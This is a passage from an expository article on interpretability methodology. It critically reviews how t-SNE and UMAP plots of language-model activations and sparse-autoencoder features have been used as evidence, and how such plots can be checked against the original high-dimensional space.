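If the linear representation hypothesis is right, the argument about mixed ancestry also applies to neural representations, because concepts combine in an activation vector much as ancestral populations combine in a mixed population. Other things being equal, a token that half expresses each of two concepts would then lie between the vectors that express only one of them. A linear projection keeps it between them, but t-SNE or UMAP may place it inside one of the two clusters.

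One defence of the plots is that single-cell counts contain measurement noise, so ignoring part of the difference between two cells can make a picture more accurate. This defence is weaker for activation vectors, because running a network twice on the same text gives the same vector, apart from rounding errors. Some of the variation between vectors may be irrelevant to a researcher's question, but later layers receive all of it and may use it, so the researcher would need a reason to treat it as noise.

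Biologists can also check an island against marker genes, which earlier laboratory work has linked to particular cell types. No comparable catalogue exists for the contents of a network's layer. A researcher can name an island after reading the sentences in it, but the name does not confirm that the island is a separate group. She does know which text produced each vector, so she can define the groups before making the plot. In the weekday example, the day names would serve the same purpose as the barcodes that recorded drug treatments.

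Researchers who study neural networks can run a test that single-cell biologists can't. RNA sequencing destroys the cell, so biologists can only compare treated cells with other, untreated ones. A network researcher can run the same sentence through a model twice, changing a single activation vector the second time. Suppose a UMAP plot shows two islands of "Friday" vectors, one from sentences about deadlines and one from sentences about weekends. The researcher can replace a vector from the first island with the average vector of the second. If the model then continues the sentence with weekend plans, it uses the difference between the two averages. This doesn't show that a gap separates the groups, because the averages of two halves of one continuous cloud would also differ.

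## Plots of language model activations and sparse autoencoder features

Researchers have published t-SNE and UMAP plots of activation vectors, of feature directions and, in one recent study, of vectors that measure how much each part of a network matters for a token. Some of these plots have led to findings that hold up without the plot, but researchers have used others to support claims that can't be inferred from a plot.

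### Activation atlases

An early example is the activation atlas, a 2019 map of activations in the image classifier InceptionV1, which computes an activation vector for each of many overlapping patches of a photograph. Researchers ran a million photographs through the network, kept the vector of one random patch from each, and reduced the vectors to two dimensions with UMAP or t-SNE. They then laid a grid over the plot, averaged the activation vectors in each cell, and generated an artificial image for each cell that would produce roughly that average in the network. The resulting map has regions of fur, water, fruit and text.

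The vectors are averaged in the original space, but the plot determines which ones share an average. If false neighbours share a cell, their average may resemble none of them, and the image may then show something the network does not represent. The makers also traced smooth paths through the atlas, for example from water over a beach to rocky cliffs. They cautioned that they had drawn these paths in the plot and did not know how the paths run in the original space. They tried clustering algorithms instead of the grid, but found the images subjectively worse and harder to interpret.

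Their best evidence came from an experiment on the network itself. To compare two classes, they placed each activation horizontally by how much more it contributed to one class than to the other, so one axis had a defined meaning. In the comparison of grey whales with great white sharks, one image on the shark side looked like the red stitching of a baseball. When they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark. They tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the patches produced the intended wrong answer about 40% of the time. The plot gave them the idea for the experiment, but the result doesn't depend on the plot's distances being accurate.

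### Maps of feature directions

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model, using dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features, and plotted all 20,992 feature directions in a single UMAP. The plot had tight clusters for features that respond to Arabic script and to base64, a way of writing computer data as text. The smallest dictionary had one base64 feature, the middle one had three and the largest had many more, a pattern the researchers call feature splitting. They took the plot as confirmation that similar features have small angles between their directions.

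The clusters show that features with related meanings are often neighbours. But UMAP gives every point's nearest neighbour a weight of 1, however far away it is, so the angles between features have to be measured from the feature directions themselves. Combining the three dictionaries also makes clusters tighter, because all three describe the same activation vectors and one feature can appear in each as nearly the same direction. Combining them helps readers see features split, but it exaggerates how closely the features of any single dictionary are packed.

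Bricken and colleagues also traced feature splitting without using the plot. They computed the cosine similarity between two features' activations on the tokens where at least one of them was active, and linked pairs that scored above about 0.4. The links showed how the three features that responded to technical text in the smallest dictionary split into more specific features in the larger dictionaries and sometimes merged again.

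A year later, Templeton and colleagues mapped the neighbourhoods of single features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic reports that the Golden Gate Bridge feature lies near features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, and that a feature for inner conflict lies near features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances and the phrase "catch-22". The researchers chose these neighbours by the cosine similarity of the feature directions and used UMAP only to arrange them on the page. The lists of neighbours are therefore good evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that the model's organisation of concepts corresponds "at least somewhat" to human ideas of similarity, although a few striking examples may not be typical. Their arrangement on the page adds little evidence. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* presents the inner conflict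 map to lay readers as a picture of how related features group together. These readers are likely to compare the distances between groups too, which UMAP preserves poorly.

### Structure in the plot as an argument

In 2024, *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used UMAP plots to argue that the positions of feature directions carry information that the superposition hypothesis leaves out. If a list of features, with a description of each and a record of when it fires, explained everything important about a layer, the positions of the feature directions would be arbitrary as long as the directions were nearly perpendicular, and a UMAP plot of them "should be a random mess". Real plots contain structure that people can explore for hours. The post also cites the finding that weekday features lie on a circle in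 the right order.

Random directions do not necessarily produce a random-looking plot. Irizarry's experiment with a single Gaussian cloud showed that UMAP can split random points into groups, so structure in a plot of feature directions is not by itself evidence that the directions are not random. The features' labels are better evidence. UMAP does not use them, so if the dots in an island share a meaning, the directions must be related to the meanings. This still supports the post's conclusion, but a table of each feature's nearest neighbours would support it just as well.

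*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allows for a more sophisticated version of the superposition hypothesis in which correlations between features also help explain the geometry. A commenter objects that this concedes the post's whole argument, because the full set of correlations nearly determines the positions of the feature directions.

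One of the researchers who found the weekday circle also replied that such shapes had been rare. His team grouped features by the cosines between their directions and inspected PCA plots of 500 groups from GPT-2 small and about 2,000 from Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B, only the weekdays and months seemed clearly interesting, though he adds that the method may have missed other shapes. The post had already raised this problem, since a circle fits in two dimensions and is one of the easiest shapes to notice.

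### Cosines between random and trained directions

To judge a plot of feature directions, we need to know what random directions would look like to the algorithm. Google's Gemma 2 2B has activation vectors with 2,304 entries. For two directions $u$ and $v$ of length one, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, and

$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

The cosine between random directions in $d$ dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.02 for $d = 2{,}304$. Squared distances between random unit vectors are therefore typically within about 2% of 2. These vectors are nearly equidistant, much like the data for which Bergam and colleagues showed that changes of 1% can produce a completely different t-SNE plot.

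UMAP uses only each point's nearest neighbours, whose cosines are extreme values. Among 65,000 random directions, the one nearest to any given direction has a cosine of about 0.087 with it, and the fifteenth nearest about 0.073. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine, so the two distances differ by about 0.014. After UMAP's local rescaling, that difference lowers the neighbour weight from 1 to about 0.1.

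These neighbours are easily lost. Suppose someone retrains the dictionary and every direction tilts at random by 8 degrees, so that its cosine with the original direction is 0.99. The cosine between any two directions then shifts by about 0.004, several times the typical gap between successive neighbours. By this calculation, four or five of the 15 neighbours change. A close relative with a cosine of 0.5 would remain the nearest neighbour, because the same tilt lowers its cosine only to about 0.49.

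Training cannot make the directions much closer to perpendicular, on average, than random ones. In 2,304 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between 65,000 directions is at least 0.0205, and for random directions it is 0.0208. A trained dictionary can therefore differ from a random one mainly by having some pairs of directions that are much closer together.

The finding that similar features have small angles between them implies that some pairs are much closer together than random directions. At a cosine of 0.5 the squared distance is 1, half the usual value, and at 0.3 it is 1.4. Both are far below 1.83, the squared distance to the nearest random neighbour, so the links between such features would survive small changes. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, whose work appears below, measured cosines of about 0.9 between some of their activation vectors, but they did not measure the angles between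 feature directions.

One plot of a dictionary may mix reliable and arbitrary parts. Base64 features with close relatives would form a stable island. A feature whose highest cosine is around 0.09 is no closer to any other feature than chance would produce, but UMAP still gives it 15 neighbours and a place on the page. This would often happen to features that never fire, which may have stayed near their random starting directions. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result. A researcher could test it by listing the highest cosine of every feature, then running UMAP on the dictionary and on an equal number of random directions.

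### Why related features lie close together

If some directions are closer than chance, the next question is why. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this in a network small enough for them to know every feature. They took passages of Wikipedia and recorded which of 10,000 common words each passage contained, as a list of zeros and ones. An autoencoder compressed each list to $m$ numbers and reconstructed it. If $f_j$ is 1 when word $j$ is present, the reconstruction of word $i$ is

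$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $w_i$ is the direction the network has learned for word $i$, $b_i$ is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The sum is the interference from the other words in the passage.

Interference between the directions for two words can help a network when the words often occur together, although in the usual account of superposition it is noise, and the best network keeps the directions as perpendicular as it can. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so if their directions are close, the presence of "December" adds to the evidence for "Christmas". Placing the directions close together also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of all the directions add up to about 10,000, one per word, if the network represents each word separately, but they can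 add up to as little as $m$ if it relies fully on the correlations.

Prieto and colleagues made UMAP plots of the 10,000 word directions. With $m = 200$, the plot had distinct clusters for categories such as verbs, names and sports. With $m = 800$, the clusters were weaker, but they became distinct again when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. To colour the plots, a language model grouped 4,000 words by meaning and the researchers corrected the groups by hand. This grouping did not depend on the plots, so the match between colours and clusters is evidence that the clusters reflect meaning.

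The comparison of strong and weak clusters is less well supported. UMAP rescales the distances around every point, so readers cannot tell from two plots which of two sets of directions is more clustered. The spaces also differ in dimension, and random directions have typical cosines of 0.07 in 200 dimensions and 0.035 in 800. The average cosine within and between categories would show which set is more clustered.

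Prieto and colleagues did make such measurements for the months, whose co-occurrences in the text follow the calendar, with January appearing more often with February and December than with August. PCA showed a circle both in the text data and in the learned directions. They also found that the overlaps between the month directions vanish as $m$ grows, while Roman numerals keep their ordered structure for longer. The circle therefore comes from the statistics of the text. This agrees with Apollo Research's view that the positions of features carry information, but here that information is largely about which words occur together.

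The paper also gives cases where this explanation fails. In one, a network learned to tell the relative positions of pairs of American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair appeared twice, so the data contained no correlations between cities. A linear readout of the city vectors still recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Keeping only the directions that encode the coordinates lowered the network's accuracy only slightly, from 98% to 93%, while removing just those directions lowered it to 22%. A map or a ring can thus arise from correlations or because the network computes with the underlying quantity. The two can look alike in a plot, and distinguishing them required co-occurrence data and an intervention.

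### Starting from a concept

Most dictionaries are too large to plot usefully in full. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, built a tool that starts from a list of concepts. One list has 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories such as food and mammals, and another has 1,683 academic subjects. The tool searches 65,000 features in each of 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B for those whose written descriptions resemble a concept, using a text similarity cutoff of 0.5, and shows them in a UMAP plot beside a ball mapper graph.

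A ball mapper graph uses distances in the original space. The program picks features as centres and draws a ball of the same radius around each, until every feature is in a ball. Each ball becomes a node, and the program links two nodes if their balls share a feature. By default, it shrinks the radius until no ball has more than five features.

The UMAP plots and ball mapper graphs sometimes disagreed. For the everyday concepts, UMAP showed one dense group in the early layers, two large clusters in the middle layers, and a more integrated group in the late layers. Yan and colleagues interpreted this as the model learning broad ideas, specialising them and then combining them. The ball mapper graph, however, showed several smaller clusters in the middle layers. The number of islands in a UMAP plot can change with its settings, and each layer is a separate run on a different selection of features,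 so the two clusters are weak evidence of how the model processes concepts. In another example, two features for music albums were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP plot distorted their closeness.

The evidence is better where the pictures agree. In both views, features for food and for electronic devices were mixed in the first layer and better separated in the last. However, ball mapper also has trouble with near-equidistant data. If nearly all the distances are about the same, a radius slightly below that value leaves most features alone in their balls, while one slightly above it puts nearly all of them in a single ball. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the results also depend on the quality of the machine-written descriptions. For example, a search for "fox" retrieved features about Fox News in layer after layer, although their nearest neighbour was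 a feature for "wolf".

### Directions or activations?

Common tokens get many dots in a plot of activation vectors and rare ones few, whereas a feature gets one dot in a plot of feature directions however rarely it fires. The two kinds of plot can also show different shapes, for reasons that Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* explains. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained SAEs on artificial data lying on spheres, doughnuts and other shapes, and found three ways in which a dictionary can represent them:

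- Each point on the shape gets a feature of its own.
- A few shared features serve as axes, and their amounts give a point's position on the shape.
- A moderate number of features each cover a region, and the regions partly overlap.

In real networks, Goodfire found a curve that represents temperature, with one feature firing at the cold end and another at the hot end. A plot of the feature directions would show these features as two dots among thousands, but not the curve between them.

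A researcher looking for a shape must therefore plot activation vectors, or at least the part of them that a group of features accounts for. The weekday team reconstructed the activations from one group of features at a time and applied PCA. Another reply on LessWrong reports that PCA on the weekday feature directions alone also puts the days in the right order, but far less clearly.

Researchers disagree about how to find groups of features. The weekday study got interesting groups from the cosines between feature directions but nothing useful from a measure of how often features fire together. Goodfire has found many curved shapes in Llama 3.1 8B by grouping features whose firing patterns are statistically dependent. The two projects used different models, dictionaries and statistics, so it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

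### Large entries and the choice of distance

For feature directions of length one, Euclidean and cosine distance give the same neighbours. Activation vectors vary in length, so the two distances can give different neighbours. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) found that the vector of the first token in a text is far longer than the others in the middle layers of both GPT-2 and LLaMA 7B. In LLaMA, this happened with almost any token they put first. They left the first token out of their UMAP plots and used cosine distance, reasoning that features correspond to directions.

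Sun and others described "massive activations", in which a few entries of a vector are far larger than the rest. Such entries can largely determine a Euclidean neighbour graph. Suppose that 767 entries vary from token to token with a standard deviation of 1 and one entry varies with a standard deviation of 30. The 767 entries together add about 1,534 to the average squared distance between two vectors, and the large one alone adds 1,800.

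Ning and colleagues note that vectors of unusual length do not affect cosine distance. This is true when only the length is unusual, but a few large entries also change a vector's direction. If two vectors of 768 entries both have 100 in the same entry and unrelated values of typical size 1 elsewhere, their cosine similarity is about 0.93, so a single shared entry would make them close neighbours by cosine distance. Rescaling every entry to the same spread removes this effect, but it also gives entries that hardly vary as much influence as the others.

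A drawback of cosine distance is that it ignores how strongly a vector expresses a concept. If two tokens express only the same concept, but one expresses it three times as strongly, the cosine distance between them is zero.

### Attention outputs, MLP outputs and a run of vertical bars

Ning and colleagues used their plots to compare the outputs of the attention step in each layer with those of the MLP step that follows it. Their LLaMA data came from 64 passages of old books, each 2,048 tokens long, and they first reduced the vectors from 4,096 to 512 dimensions with PCA. They fitted UMAP on 100,000 randomly chosen vectors from the middle layers and then placed 500,000 others in the plot. They did the same for a model they call GPT-2 Large, although the 12 layers they describe match the smallest GPT-2. In both models, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs occupied distinct regions.

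The separation appeared in every repeat of the UMAP runs. It also appeared in PCA plots, where a nonlinear layout cannot have created the gap. But the PCA plots showed averages over all the passages, so they establish only that the average outputs differ, not that a gap separates the individual vectors. The UMAP plots show individual vectors, but UMAP can exaggerate a gap. Together, the plots make it likely that most vectors have neighbours of their own kind. Computing the share of such neighbours in the original space would measure this directly.

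The repeated runs also exposed a problem with outliers. In three of the six LLaMA plots in the paper, a few remote dots squeezed everything else into a smaller area, in one case severely. The researchers looked for the cause in 15 of the 64 passages and found such outliers in two. One passage had a single outlier, the MLP output for a full stop in a recipe. The other had 137, all from the attention output of one layer. Of these, 134 were for the vertical bar character "|", presumably from a table, and the remaining three were also for pieces of formatting.

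The dots for the recipe outlier and one of the vertical bars nearly overlapped, although their vectors had a cosine of only about 0.08. These unrelated vectors ended up as nearest neighbours in the plot because both were far from everything else. The vectors for the vertical bars had cosines of around 0.9 with one another.

Ning and colleagues ruled out very short vectors, whose direction would be meaningless, as the cause. They spent a day adjusting the settings without removing the outliers. They were puzzled that fitting UMAP on 500,000 vectors nearly always produced extreme outliers, while fitting on 100,000 often produced none. Repetition could explain part of this. If a text contains more near-copies of one vector than n_neighbors, each copy's nearest neighbours can all be other copies. The group then has no links to the other points, so no attractive force pulls it towards them. A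 sample of 100,000 from their 5.8 million vectors would include about two of the 137 outliers, while a sample of 500,000 would include about 12, so larger samples are more likely to contain a closed group. This explanation is untested and does not account for the lone full stop.

Such groups are common in activations from text, because tokens from one passage share a context, the same token recurs many times, and every token contributes a vector at each layer. An island in a plot of these vectors may contain only tokens from one document or copies of one punctuation mark. "Activation Atlas" avoids most of this problem by taking a single patch from each photograph. Plots of language model activations can use one token per text, but this requires running the model on many more texts.

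Ning and colleagues chose UMAP over t-SNE because it "better maintains global relationships", a claim for which Kobak and Linderman found no evidence. They switched to PCA to plot the effect of a token's position in the text, because UMAP does not preserve geometric shapes. The PCA plots showed that GPT-2's position vectors form a helix, as other researchers had already described.

### Tokens as cells in an embryo

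Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, argue most explicitly that patterns in a UMAP plot are real. They plotted tokens the way developmental biologists plot cells. Their model is small, with two layers, 16 attention heads and 3 million weights. For each token in its context, they computed a vector of 16 susceptibilities, one per head. To get each susceptibility, they randomly perturbed that head's weights and measured how the model's overall error and its error on that token varied together. A negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it works against the prediction.

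The team drew 20,000 tokens from each of 13 collections of text, scaled the 16 columns to the same spread, and ran UMAP with n_neighbors set to 45. The plot at the end of training shows a long, thin body that they call the rainbow serpent. Types of token, such as word endings, numbers and opening parts of words, form coloured bands along it. Plots from earlier in training show the body growing thicker as the model learns to continue repeated sequences, a well-studied ability called induction. They also show a previously undescribed "fin" of spaces and line breaks.

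Wang and colleagues acknowledge that UMAP distorts global structure and density. They argue that UMAP cannot have created the patterns they discuss, because these are large-scale and depend on which points are near each other in both the plot and the original space. They varied n_neighbors from 15 to the equivalent of about 8,000 and kept only the patterns that appeared in every plot. They also varied the minimum spacing between dots and trained three more models from different random starts. The plots of all four models showed a similar body with a fin.

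These checks rule out accidents of a single run or setting, which most published plots don't do. They don't rule out errors that UMAP makes every time, such as narrowing a broad shape to a strand or widening a gap. Large structures in the plot can be distorted too, because UMAP preserves large distances worse than small ones. The argument depends on points being near each other in the original space, and confirming that requires measuring distances there.

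The team checked some of these patterns with principal component analysis. The first principal component accounts for 95% of the variance and runs along the serpent's body, so the data are elongated in that direction. The thickening also has a linear counterpart, as the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between training steps 9,000 and 17,500.

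The fin is harder to judge. It disappears in a plot of the first three principal components, where its tokens form a dense cluster inside the body. Wang and colleagues infer that the fourth and later components separate it from the body. These components hold only about 1.6% of the variance. UMAP can still show such a small effect because it compares each token only with its near neighbours, and the small components can determine which tokens are nearest among those at about the same place along the body. The fin's size in the UMAP plot therefore doesn't show how important it is in the data.

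The number of spaces preceding each space is better evidence, because UMAP did not receive it as input. The spaces in the fin follow other spaces, and on average this number increases towards the fin's outer edge. The researchers also averaged the 16 susceptibilities directly, grouped by the number of preceding spaces, and found that the averages change with this number. Without relying on the plot, this result supports their claim that the model distinguishes spaces by how many came before. They have not yet explained how the model does this.

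The evidence that the fin breaks off from the body during training and later reattaches is weaker. Only two of the four models showed the detachment, although the detached cluster stayed separate with n_neighbors raised to 125. Whether a gap opened in the original space depends on the links between the fin and the body at each stage.

Wang and colleagues leave open whether the method works for larger models. Their data also suit UMAP unusually well, because the susceptibility vectors have only 16 entries and vary mostly along one line, and two principal components kept 98% of their variance. The activation vectors of Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, and two principal components kept only 6.6% of the variance in the Wikipedia paragraph vectors.

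## Checking a plot against the original space

Anyone who makes a t-SNE or UMAP plot still has the original vectors and can measure how closely the plot matches them. These measurements can show that a plot is poor overall or that particular dots are badly placed. Finding out whether the data contain a particular gap or ring usually requires testing for it in the original space.

### One number for a whole plot

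Trustworthiness and continuity, like kNN recall, measure errors about neighbours, but they take account of how large each error is. For trustworthiness, choose a number $k$ and find each point's false neighbours, meaning the dots that are among its $k$ nearest in the plot but not in the original space. If $r(i,j)$ is the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$ in the original space, each false neighbour costs $r(i,j) - k$. With $n$ points, the score is

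$$T = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n - 3k - 1)} \sum_i \sum_{j \in F_i} \big(r(i,j) - k\big)$$

where $F_i$ is the set of false neighbours of point $i$. The fraction scales the total so that a plot without false neighbours scores 1 and the worst possible plot scores 0. Continuity uses the same formula for separated neighbours, with ranks taken from the plot.

These scores are often close to 1 even for plots that lose most neighbours. Suppose that $k$ is 10 and that each point's ten nearest neighbours in a plot of 10,000 points rank around 100th in the original space. The kNN recall is 0, but the trustworthiness is 0.99. For the 486,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, the trustworthiness would be 0.998 even if the neighbours in the plot ranked around 1,000th in the original space.

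The correlation between distances in the original space and in the plot depends mostly on long distances. Each point's ten nearest neighbours account for about 0.1% of the pairs among 10,000 points, so a plot could scramble every small neighbourhood and hardly change the correlation. On the four datasets of de Bodt and colleagues, t-SNE kept the most neighbours, while PCA and MDS had the highest correlations. A researcher can make either kind of plot look better by reporting only the share of neighbours kept or only the correlation.

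De Bodt and colleagues add that a score is hard to interpret on its own, because the best score possible for a two-dimensional plot of a dataset is usually unknown. A recall of 0.26 can be compared with the recall of another plot of the same data, but it doesn't show whether the plot is good enough. Averages also hide local errors. For example, the ring that broke at one point still had a recall of 0.996.

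### Repeated runs and clusterings

Rerunning the algorithm with a new random seed tests the stability of only the layout, because the neighbour weights stay essentially the same. Resampling the data tests the neighbour graph too. The program DynamicViz plots many random resamples and measures how much each point's distances to its neighbours vary across the plots.

Stable plots can still be wrong. Liu and colleagues used DynamicViz to choose a perplexity for cells from mouse brains. This gave 10, the value with the least variation, but the plot at 10 had many small clusters that they considered spurious. Plots at 95 and 145 did not have these clusters. They judged the clusters by eye, but the result fits the earlier experiments in which few neighbours produced fragments.

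Another common check is to cluster the vectors before reducing their dimensions, then colour the plot by cluster. This check is not independent if the clustering program uses the same neighbour graph as the plot, as the Swiss roll showed. In that case, a match shows that the layout reproduced the graph, but not that the graph describes the data well. A mismatch is more informative because it points to a layout error or a poor clustering.

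k-means works with distances to cluster centres, so it does not share the neighbour graph. However, it returns as many clusters as the user asks for, even from a single cloud. Its output needs a comparison with data that have no groups, which a researcher can make by shuffling each entry of the activation vectors separately across tokens.

Comparing a result with one from random data can overturn it. A paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2025 reported that categories of concepts form polytopes, shapes with flat faces such as triangles and tetrahedra, inside a language model. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with random concepts and found the same geometry.

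### scDEED and its reliability scores

A score for each dot can show where in a plot the errors are. Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, score each cell by comparing its neighbours before and after the reduction. The method has six steps:

1. Shuffle the values of each gene separately across the cells. This removes the relations between cells but keeps the range of values for every gene.
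2. Reduce the real and the shuffled data with PCA, if the usual procedure includes this step.
3. Run t-SNE or UMAP on both datasets with the same settings.
4. For each real cell, take the nearest half of all cells in the data that went into the plot, ordered from nearest to farthest, and record their distances from the cell in the plot. Do the same for the nearest half in the plot. The correlation between the two lists of distances is the cell's reliability score.
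5. Compute the same scores for the shuffled data.
6. Call a cell dubious if its score is no higher than the 5th percentile of the shuffled scores, and trustworthy if it is at least as high as the 95th. Other cells get no label.

Suppose the lists contain only four cells, and a cell's four nearest dots are 1, 2, 3 and 4 units away. If the plot kept the original order, both lists are 1, 2, 3, 4 and the score is 1. If the cell's true nearest neighbour landed 9 units away, the list in the original order might be 9, 1, 2, 3, which gives a score of -0.61.

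Xia and colleagues also use the method to choose settings, by trying many and keeping those with the fewest dubious cells. They applied it to a published t-SNE plot of 24,985 cells from Hydra, a small freshwater animal. At the original perplexity of 40, 4.8% of the cells were dubious. One type of neuron appeared as two clusters, one made up of dubious cells, although their gene activity was hardly distinguishable. At a perplexity of 230, only 0.5% were dubious and the two clusters joined. The improvement was smaller for a UMAP plot of 29,297 lung cells, where the share of dubious cells fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. Even at the best settings, only 59% of the lung cells counted as trustworthy.

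A cell counts as "trustworthy" in this method if its score is better than most scores from shuffled data, which is a low bar. The lists for Hydra also contain about 12,500 cells each, so the ten nearest neighbours have almost no effect on the score. The method mainly tests whether cells at middle distances are in roughly the right order. Xia and colleagues chose this range to check the positions of neighbouring clusters, but the Hydra plot did not preserve these well. At the best perplexity, 99.1% of the cells were trustworthy, yet on average only 44% of a cluster's four nearest clusters in the original space were still among its four nearest in the plot.

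### Perturbation and singularity scores

Liu and colleagues designed two scores to find places where the plot jumps. Both use the leave-one-out map, which freezes all the other dots and finds the best position for one point. If $f_i(x)$ is the position that the map gives point $i$ when its vector is $x$, and $y_i$ is the dot's actual position, the perturbation score is

$$\max_{e}\; \|f_i(x_i + \lambda e) - y_i\|$$

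To score a dot, the method moves its vector a distance $\lambda$, chosen by the user, in each of six directions $e$, forwards and backwards along the first three principal components. The score is the largest distance the dot moves in response. A high score means that a moderate change in the vector would move the dot elsewhere on the page, so its cluster membership is uncertain.

The singularity score measures how sensitive a dot's position is to tiny changes. It is the inverse of the smallest curvature of the loss around the dot, which is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. A small push moves a dot 100 times as far in a direction where the curvature is 0.01 as in one where it is 1. High scores mark places where the plot may have fractured into small pieces.

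To choose a perplexity, Liu and colleagues compute the singularity scores at many values and average the highest 5% at each. As the perplexity rises, this average falls steeply and then levels off. They recommend a perplexity at or just above the bend in the curve (the elbow). The positions of the high scores can also help with the choice. In data from mouse embryonic stem cells, the high scores were scattered at low perplexity, but at the elbow they tended to lie farther from the cluster's centre in four of five clusters.

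t-SNE had placed photographs of textures inside three of the CIFAR-10 clusters, and Liu and colleagues tested how well the perturbation score separated these textures from each cluster's true members. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.75, meaning a randomly chosen texture scored higher than a randomly chosen true member three times out of four. Guessing would give 0.5. Two standard methods for detecting outliers, kernel PCA and a one-class support vector machine, reached 0.70 and 0.41. The score is therefore useful for finding dots that may be misplaced, but too unreliable to settle whether any single dot is.

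It did better at finding a tear. When t-SNE split a Swiss roll of 1,000 points into two pieces, the high scores lay exactly along the break. DynamicViz marked the break but also both ends of the roll, and scDEED marked most of the points. On the stem cells, one of scDEED's two rules for choosing a perplexity picked 3, the value that had fragmented the plot. Xia and colleagues found scDEED better than EMBEDR, another method that scores each dot. In both comparisons, the team was promoting its own method.

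Calculating the exact perturbation score took 35 seconds per point on a laptop, or about two days for a dataset of 5,000 points. Approximating the score and preselecting dots at the edges of clusters cut the average to 0.47 seconds per point. Calculating singularity scores for all 5,000 points took 16 seconds, but the computing time grows with the square of the number of points. For a large set of activation vectors, a researcher would have to score a sample.

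Both scores can miss stable mistakes. If a poor start splits the weekday vectors into two islands, a dot deep inside either island may hardly move when its vector changes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that starting positions and optimisation can cause errors that their scores do not capture. The six test directions may also be too few for activation vectors. If the first three principal components hold as little of their variance as they do for the Wikipedia paragraph vectors, most of the variation goes untested.

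### Recommended practice

De Bodt and colleagues give 20 recommendations for making and publishing plots. Some apply before plotting. The researcher should decide whether she is looking for small clusters, large clusters or continuous shapes, and choose a method that suits that goal. The distance measure, the scaling of the data and the number of principal components kept can all change the result.

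While exploring, a researcher should compare several methods and several numbers of neighbours, but usually leave technical settings such as the learning rate at their defaults. Colouring the dots by information the algorithm did not receive can expose errors. For activation vectors, this could be the token, its position in the text or the document it came from. She should also investigate odd shapes, since an unusually long island, for example, can appear because someone accidentally included the sample numbers in the data.

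For publication, de Bodt and colleagues recommend using the same scale on both axes and drawing the points in random order so that one group does not hide another. They ask researchers to report the software version and settings, the range of settings they tried and any analyses that the plot prompted. Alternative plots can go in a supplement. They want researchers to test every hypothesis that a plot suggests, using evidence that does not depend on the plot.

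These practices and scores make a plot easier to judge, but they don't show which of its patterns to believe. Suppose that a plot has a recall of 0.3, that scDEED labels 95% of its dots trustworthy, and that the "Friday" dots form two islands. The recall describes the whole plot and the labels describe single dots, so neither shows whether the gap between the islands exists in the original space. Perturbation scores help more, since high scores along the edges of the gap would suggest that t-SNE cut through a continuous group. De Bodt and colleagues call for techniques that let users confirm in the original space the patterns they see in a plot. They suggest persistent homology, described below, for loops, but name no specific method for clusters.

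### What different claims need

Different claims about the geometry of activation vectors or feature directions need different evidence. The table below starts with the claims that are easiest to check.

| Claim | Evidence in the original space | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Two vectors are neighbours | Their distance and their rank in each other's neighbour lists | Random vectors of the same dimension have neighbours just as close |
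| One group is closer to a second group than to a third | Average distances between the groups | The difference is small compared with the variation between samples |
| Two groups are separate | Few links between them, and a gap that also appears in new vectors | Vectors for intermediate inputs fill the gap |
| The vectors form one continuous shape | Links along the whole shape, and intermediate inputs that land in between | Holes remain after collecting more data |
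| The shape is a ring | A loop in the data, with the items in the expected order | The two ends never join, or random data give similar loops |
| The model uses the shape | Changing a vector's position on the shape changes the output as predicted | The output stays the same, or changes in the same way whatever the new position |

To test for a gap, a researcher can project the vectors onto the line between the two groups' averages and look for an empty stretch. In high dimensions, this test can show a gap even when both groups come from the same distribution. Suppose 200 vectors, each made of 768 independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, are divided at random into two groups of 100. The groups' averages will typically be 3.9 apart, because small chance differences in 768 entries add up. On the line between the averages, the groups will look like two separate clusters. New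 vectors that were not used to compute the averages would show no difference. The researcher should therefore use some of her sentences to find the line and others to look for the gap.

Persistent homology tests for loops by growing a ball around every point. At some radius the balls join around a hole, and at a larger radius they fill it. A loop that lasts over a wide range of radii is probably a real feature of the data. When the points are nearly equidistant, though, most of the balls meet at about the same radius, so noise in hundreds of dimensions can hide a ring that lies in only two.

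A loop of this kind can have gaps. Suppose the seven days form seven tight clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon, each at distance 1 from the centre. The balls join into a loop at a radius of 0.43 and fill the centre only at a radius of 1, so the test finds a long-lasting loop even though no vectors lie between one day and the next.

### The weekday ring

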